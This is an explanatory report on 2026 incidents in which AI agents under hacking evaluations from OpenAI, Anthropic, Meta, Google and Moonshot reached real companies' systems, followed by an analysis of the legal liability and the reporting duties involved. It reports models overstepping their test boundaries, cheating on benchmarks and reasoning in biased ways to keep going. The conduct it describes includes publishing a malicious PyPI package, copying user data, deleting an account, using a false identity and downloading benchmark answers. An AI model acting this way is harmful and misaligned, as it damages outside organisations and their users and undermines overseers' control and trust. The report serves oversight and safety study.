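A better test environment might have held the agents, but their behaviour still matters because agents that kept to their instructions would not have tried to leave even a weak one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers never intended. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considers it the clearest warning yet that AI is approaching a dangerous level of ability.

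Buckley advises some caution about such readings, because an AI company that describes a spectacular attack by its own models is also advertising how capable they are. This is a fair reason to doubt how OpenAI characterized the attack, but a weaker reason to doubt that it happened, since Hugging Face had reported a serious intrusion before it knew OpenAI was involved.

### What OpenAI concluded and changed

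In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. But when OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

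OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs and, on 25 July, ended all training and use of the research model. It also removed Artifactory from the environment where it runs such tests. The company is moving risky tests into better isolated environments with two separate layers of network controls, so that a single unknown flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. It prohibits any direct or indirect route from these tests to the live internet.

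Automated monitors now check agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue, so OpenAI now also expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

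OpenAI also reports that the safeguards in its commercial products reduce the danger. In preliminary experiments, its models attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This result is more reassuring about ordinary customer use than about future hacking tests, for which evaluators deliberately remove some safeguards. The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, so the public has only the company's account of how well they work.

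Cotra told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if the agents keep the same motivations, because more capable agents will find holes that today's can't. OpenAI is also changing its training to discourage cheating and unauthorised access, and it plans to test unreleased research models, as well as the ones it sells, for such behaviour.

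## Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot test runs that reached real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic checked whether its own models had broken into anything during hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude entered an outside organisation's systems in six of them. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic says its models got out through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier.

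Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It then tried to notify the three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The first review had missed it by overlooking a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Software picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, and nothing else as serious.

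### What Claude did outside the tests

All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers. In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computer. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran the tests without its usual filters, but the models kept their safety training.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | Outside systems affected | How the run ended |
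|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | A third party's machine, with one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag in the intended target | One company's credentials and user database | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the target through a public software library | 15 computers that installed its malicious package, and one security company's database | The session timed out |
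| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company's application | The model stopped by itself |

Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Irregular had unknowingly given its fictional company the name of a real website. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model found 433 users on that site, downloaded their email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted an account.

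Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and waited for the fictional company to install it. It needed an account for this and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed public for less than an hour. Anthropic believes the 15 computers that installed it all belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter that company's database.

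In three of the four cases, Claude looked elsewhere after its intended target became unreachable or yielded nothing. OpenAI's agents had also turned to outside systems when honest attempts failed. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up once it found that its target was gone, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

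An agent that can neither finish its task nor stop will keep trying things, and some of them may affect people outside the test. Anthropic replayed the research model's run, this time giving the model a working way to quit without penalty. The model quit every time, within four steps of discovering that its target was gone.

### A misunderstanding about internet access

Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. In July, Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, agrees that the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need a controlled connection because real attackers use the internet. A live connection was therefore not an obvious fault, and Anthropic and Irregular could easily have made different assumptions about the test.

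Suppose a school hires a swimming pool for a lesson, and the school and the pool's staff each assume the other will provide a lifeguard. Nobody has removed a safeguard, and the paperwork on both sides looks complete, so the lesson goes ahead without a lifeguard unless someone checks the poolside.

Before a hacking test starts, testers can check whether the environment is isolated by trying to reach an outside website from inside it. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections, or watching the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Instead, it told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, which it mistakenly believed.

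It is still unclear what each company believed about the internet connection. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests that Irregular knew the connection was on and Anthropic did not, but Anthropic also writes that neither company knew of the misconfiguration. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls and that Irregular fixed this the same day. That sounds more like an oversight at Irregular than a disagreement between the two companies.

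Irregular stresses that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But in most runs the model presumably had a working target and little reason to look elsewhere. The rate among runs in which the target failed would be a better measure of the danger, and neither company has published it.

### How a model mistakes a real company for a fictional one

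The premise that the model had no internet access was false. Had it been true, the model could have correctly concluded that everything it could reach belonged to the exercise. A realistic-looking target is weak evidence against the premise, because test designers add realistic details on purpose. When Opus 4.7 searched for the fictional company and found a live website with the same name, it could therefore explain the site as part of the exercise.

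Evidence should eventually overturn a false premise, though. Suppose a model is 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, then finds something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 80%, and a third raises it to 99%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and reached the real internet at about the thirtieth, so it had many chances to notice that the internet was real.

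In July, Anthropic called the models' mistake "arguably" reasonable and said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models showed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

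To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original's actions one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so for about 1%. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the copies saw each result without the earlier assurance that there was no internet access.

In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, as before, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain what it did. The model dropped its original route to publication only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that it was dealing with a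 live computer on the public internet.

Clearer instructions may therefore help less than Anthropic suggested in July, when it wrote that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in tests from 25 to 28 July. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's prompt identified the networks to attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

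Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used a false identity to try to get malicious code into somebody's public software project. AISI knows of no resulting harm and is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI introduced before resuming most of its testing around the start of October.

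### How the Claude models differed

The three models in Anthropic's July account responded differently to signs that they had reached real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The internal research model, the most recent of the three, realised that it had entered a real company's systems and stopped.

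Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that it had not run a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and evidence, and only Opus 4.7 had more than one run.

Anthropic's later replays weaken the pattern further. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where the model had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so it may have backed off in the original run by luck. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

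Opus 4.7 made a different mistake from the other two. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the replayed run, it usually answered that the company was real but that it had permission to attack. Further proof that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. The model was reckless in never checking whether it had permission, but it was not knowingly ignoring a refusal.

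Anthropic has since put its models through simulated exercises whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older Opus 4.7. These rates are hard to interpret because the surroundings really were fake in this exercise, so a model that said so was right, and because the software running the exercise was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

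Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, possibly in part because Anthropic left out of its training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had worried that these exercises made models lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. All of these findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

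### Meta and Irregular's other customers

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. In a statement that Willison quotes from CNN, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access and said the model had exploited a security vulnerability.

Little else about the case is confirmed. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that Meta did not specify the model and that the name came from The Information, a technology news site. The Information also reported that the model had altered the company's internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper. The AI Incident Database lists both the model's name and the fuller account as unconfirmed by Meta.

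In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) treats the name as part of Meta's disclosure and questions how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta has not published a technical account like Anthropic's, so the public does not know which company the model entered, when it did so or whether it identified the target as real.

The common link between these cases is Irregular, which the trade publication ComplexDiscovery describes as a Tel Aviv company, formerly called Pattern Labs, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target in an Irregular test. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company would not say whether other clients were affected.

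Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had also entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test. Google said the model withdrew each time after determining that the company was real. According to Willison, Google had known since July and disclosed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before publishing its own account, which is hard to reconcile with Google's disclosure in September.

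According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular says that all four developers' cases were one issue and that it told the developers in late July. Anthropic says it found its own incidents and told Irregular on 27 July. Both accounts could be largely true if Irregular then checked its other customers' tests, which would fit OpenAI's statement that Irregular notified it on 29 July. This also suggests that Irregular, not Meta, found Meta's case, though neither company has said so publicly.

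Irregular's claim that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" is less convincing. Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one of them, the Opus 4.7 case, began with a matching name. Alan Woodward, who had also objected to calling OpenAI's models rogue, says in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

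Woodward also points out that Irregular offers three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, an obscure website that a check could miss, and somebody registering the name after the test was written. Checking names again before every run would catch a new website but would do little about a careless search. Blocking the connection would prevent harm in all three cases.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

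The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is much milder. Frontier Security, a US start-up, reported in early August that the model had reached the internet during a hacking test. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the network settings allowed some outside traffic. The model downloaded the benchmark's published answers from GitHub and read the solution instead of solving the task itself, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

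Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier ran this test independently of Moonshot and AISI, using AISI's free software. Frontier calls the result a sandbox leak, while AISI says users are responsible for configuring the software. Almost all public information about the test comes from Frontier.

Frontier treats the episode as evidence that Kimi K3 lacks adequate safeguards. The model cheated by copying public answers but did not try to enter another company's systems, so the test shows little about whether it would attack one. It does show that a score can be worthless when the agent can look up the answers. The Standard reports Frontier's warning that other capable models could find the same shortcut. This seems likely, since OpenAI's agents also went looking for solutions.

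### Whether "escape" is a fair word

The companies involved mostly reject the word "escape". Anthropic wrote that Claude had never deliberately tried to escape, and Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was not a "sandbox escape". ComplexDiscovery, like Miner, says configuration failures should be distinguished from true breakouts. "Escape" also makes the model sound more skilful than it needed to be and, like "rogue", draws attention away from the people who ran the test. But the companies have an interest in rejecting the word, because a configuration error sounds easier to fix than a model that breaks out.

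There is also a case for calling these incidents escapes, since a prisoner who walks out through an unlocked gate has still escaped. Fortune (2026) used the word for Anthropic's incidents while explaining that a misconfiguration had left the internet within reach. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model reached it through the machines it was meant to attack. These steps are ordinary in a hacking exercise, but each took the model somewhere that Anthropic had told it did not exist.

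"Escaped" fairly describes where the agents ended up, since they entered the affected companies' systems without permission, but it is misleading if it suggests that they broke through a barrier.

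## Who answers in law for an unintended break-in

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a criminal charge, lawsuit or regulatory action over the WorkOS breach. In the Hugging Face case, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve related documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue.

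WorkOS is a US company, so US law is the natural place to start. The researcher's country of residence is not public, so another country's law might also apply.

### Intentional access under US law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its most relevant provision, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and so obtains information from a protected computer. That term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, however poorly secured, so it covers nearly every company's machines. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000.

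With an escaped agent, it is hard to show that anyone acted "intentionally". Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* found that every element of a violation "seems to be sitting right there" in OpenAI's announcement. But Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, so the case lacks its central element.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could still be liable under a part of the CFAA that mentions recklessness if it disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Their argument is harder to make because the statute requires a person to have accessed the computer intentionally, even if they were only reckless about the damage.

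The statute also defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems. Copying a record leaves the original intact, so the copying at WorkOS might not count as damage. Deleting a user's account, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in one of Anthropic's tests, fits the definition much better.

Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, even though the program had spread without further direction. But Morris had released the program intending it to enter other people's computers, and misjudged only how much harm it would do. The case is useful against an operator who aims an agent at a stranger's computers and is surprised by the damage, but much less so against one who never meant the agent to leave a test environment.

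### Three hypothetical operators

The law is clear when an operator tells an agent to get into a particular company's customer database without permission. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) predicts that courts will treat the agent as a tool for carrying out the operator's intention, as they would any other program. An operator who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find is probably in the same position, because the operator still intends to enter somebody's computer without permission.

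A ruling of 4 August 2026 supports this view. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's site for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a federal appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the agent's help. This suggests that the person who runs an agent is more likely to be the defendant than the company that built it. But the court was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, and it left open whether the answer might differ for an agent that is more autonomous or that communicates directly with a site's servers.

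An evaluator who carefully isolates an agent and checks the isolation looks very unlikely to be convicted under the CFAA if the agent gets out through an unknown flaw, because the evaluator did not intend to enter any outside computer. Alston & Bird adds that the analysis could change if the operator had ignored earlier warnings or knowingly given the agent too much access.

The hardest case is an operator who knows that an agent has an open internet connection, gives it a hacking task and leaves it unwatched for five days. This is careless, but the operator has not chosen to break into anything. A prosecutor might turn to wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That argument would be much stronger against someone who saw the agent reach a stranger's server and then switched off the alerts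 than against someone who forgot to look. It is also unclear how far a doctrine about knowledge can satisfy a statute that requires intentional access.

If the operator realises during the run that the agent has entered a real company and lets it continue, the later access is much easier to call intentional.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. The Amazon ruling came a day later but did not settle the question, because Perplexity's users had asked the agent to visit Amazon.

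### The policy on good-faith security research

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research, according to its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. The department has archived the announcement, but its manual for prosecutors still contained the policy's 2022 text in May 2026, and the department does not appear to have revised it since.

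On 2 June 2026, however, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Alston & Bird notes that the order does not expand the CFAA. The intent requirement therefore still applies, but the order may make prosecutors more willing to bring doubtful cases.

Section 9-48.000 of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual defines good-faith research as entering a computer only for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. Researchers must also work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer.

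This describes someone who looks for a weakness in a company's product and reports it. A benchmark run that accidentally reaches a company's computers fits poorly, because the researcher was testing an agent and had no purpose in accessing those computers. A sympathetic prosecutor could still say that the whole project was security research and that the researcher intended nothing else. Whether the researcher met the requirement to avoid harm would then depend largely on how carefully they had isolated the agent.

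Such a researcher would probably get more help from another part of the policy, which says the department will not charge anyone with unauthorised access unless that person "knew of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. An operator who did not know that an agent had reached a company could not have known those facts. This protection applies whether or not the work counts as research, but it ends if the operator finds out and lets the agent carry on.

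Access to a company's systems requires permission even if its security is poor. The policy says that a technical barrier can show a defendant that access is off limits even if the barrier fails. A weak password is still a sign that access is restricted, though it would show that the operator knew this only if the operator was aware of the password.

The policy guides federal prosecutors, but defendants cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors or the company whose systems the agent entered. When the policy came out, *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (Ahn and Contarino, 2022) warned security researchers that they might still face civil liability.

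### Intent and knowledge in the UK

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a prosecutor must prove that a person made a computer do something with intent to gain unauthorised access to a program or data, and that the person knew at the time that the access was unauthorised. This knowledge requirement roughly matches the American policy, but it is part of the offence, so a British defendant does not have to rely on a prosecutor's restraint.

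Section 1 clearly covers an operator who sends an agent to break into a company, but not one whose well-isolated agent escapes. It also covers an operator who sends an agent to break into whatever it finds, because the section does not require an intention to enter any particular computer.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes a possible gap in the law where an operator is only negligent or reckless in releasing a dangerous system. Section 3 of the Act does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but here too the person must know that their act is unauthorised. Operators who were careless but did not know this may therefore escape prosecution in both countries.

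Parliament could create an offence of recklessly releasing such an agent. That would give operators a stronger reason to check their test environments, but it would also discourage them from reporting accidents.

### What an operator owes to strangers

A civil claim for negligence does not require intent. The claimant has to show that the operator breached a duty of care it owed and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. According to Mondaq, negligence may suit the Hugging Face case better than the CFAA, since OpenAI chose to run models with reduced safeguards in an environment that failed to contain them.

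American courts sometimes judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. The test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Suppose an agent in an unchecked test environment has a 1 in 200 chance of entering a stranger's system, and such an accident costs the stranger $100,000 on average. The expected harm is $500. A $100 check that prevents four-fifths of these accidents would reduce the expected harm by $400, so a careful operator would run the check.

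Nobody knows the real figures, but checking for an open connection takes minutes, and an operator would struggle to explain skipping the check. By contrast, an operator can't fix an unknown flaw in the barrier beforehand, although live monitoring might still limit the harm.

The operator must also have been able to foresee the general kind of harm. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent under English law if the flaw was not reasonably evident, but that the publicity may make later escapes foreseeable. By late October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had reached real companies. Anyone who began a hacking test after that would struggle to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

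It is less clear what a lone researcher should have done about it. Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. A court is unlikely to expect one person to build the safeguards OpenAI can afford, but a researcher who can't contain a hacking agent could choose not to run it.

Even a careless operator might not have to pay for every loss, because American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages to strangers for purely financial losses. When a company's records are copied, its main losses are likely to be of this kind, namely investigators' fees and staff time. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes extending the duty of care to economic or emotional injury when an AI model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Abungu proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement in claimants' favour,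 but only for personal injury, so the change would not help a company in WorkOS's position.

The CFAA allows civil claims for the cost of responding to a break-in if the losses reach $5,000 within a year and the victim sues within two years. But the claimant must first show a violation, which again raises the question of intent. After an accidental break-in, a company might therefore be unable to recover its costs under the CFAA. It could have a claim for negligence instead, but that might not cover those costs either.

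Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even without fault, would close this gap. In the old English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner had to pay after water from his reservoir burst through forgotten shafts into a neighbour's mine, even though he hadn't known the shafts were connected to it. An escaped agent resembles the water, but according to UK Human Rights Blog, the rule is unlikely to be extended to AI because negligence law can deal with most of the reported incidents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are also unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

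### The victim's own security

An operator facing a negligence claim would probably point to the victim's own mistakes. At WorkOS these would include the open API and the predictable credential, and the operator could also cite the company's statement that better controls would have reduced or prevented the breach.

Most American states reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If a company lost $200,000 and a court found it 40% responsible, the company would recover $120,000. Many states award nothing to a claimant who was mostly to blame, and a few award nothing to one who bore any of the blame. English courts also reduce damages when the claimant was careless.

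Independent Tribune reports that customers might also sue the breached company for losing their data, and that several defendants in one case could bring claims against one another. WorkOS's customers would find any claim much harder to support if the researcher really did delete the only copy taken, because they would have little harm to show.

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who developed or used an AI system, such as a hacking agent, from arguing that the technology itself was at fault. They may still argue that others share responsibility or that their own conduct did not cause the injury.

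Some agents' actions also breach a contract. After the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, GitHub reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that a contract claim may be the most immediate legal route in such cases. This would do little for a company whose internal tool has no terms for outsiders to accept.

### Telling people and authorities about a breach

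A company's duty to report a breach does not depend on whether the intruder meant any harm. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, a controller must notify its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. It need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must explain any delay beyond 72 hours and can supply missing details later.

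The GDPR can apply to a company outside the EU, for example if it offers goods or services to people in the EU. Names and work email addresses count as personal data. WorkOS does not appear to have said publicly whether the GDPR covers any of the copied records or whether the company notified an authority.

If a company covered by the GDPR became aware of such a breach at 15:00 in Paris on Friday 30 October, it would have to notify the authority by 15:00 on Monday 2 November, because weekends count. The intruder's first entry on 25 October would not affect the deadline, which runs from when the company became aware. European guidance treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A public bulletin on the Monday would not count as notice to the authority.

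If someone came forward on the Tuesday and promised that the data was gone, that promise might lower the risk to the people concerned, but the deadline would already have passed. If the breach was likely to put those people at high risk, the company would also have to tell them directly, without undue delay.

WorkOS may instead have held some of the records on behalf of its customers. A company that handles personal data for another organisation, called a processor, must notify that organisation of a breach without undue delay. The 72-hour duty to notify the authority then falls on the customer. This could apply to the end users' addresses in WorkOS's support discussions, depending on its contracts and how it used the messages.

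American states have their own notification laws, which usually cover more sensitive combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or an email address with its password. These laws often don't cover business contact details alone, so a company may have to report the same breach in Europe but not in much of the United States.

### Reporting duties for AI developers

Breach laws put the duty on whoever held the records. The newer laws on AI incidents put it on the developers of large models.

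California's SB 53, which regulates the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), Kevin Frazier says the legislators behind such state laws probably thought they had covered incidents like this one.

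The EU's AI Act is broader in some respects. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Copying personal data might count as such a breach, but how serious the breach must be is unsettled. A voluntary code for these developers mentions cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for a first report. The Act also exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that its developer never meant to release.

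Neither law is aimed at a lone researcher who runs a public tool on someone else's model. The researcher has not developed a powerful model, and copying a company's sales records is far below California's threshold. The model's developer might have duties, but it may not know what the agent did.

A researcher in this position has legal reasons to keep quiet. Coming forward gives the company evidence for a lawsuit, and the Justice Department's policy does not guarantee that the researcher won't be prosecuted. WorkOS publicly thanked the researcher for contacting it, but doing so does not waive any legal claim it has or prevent prosecutors from bringing charges.
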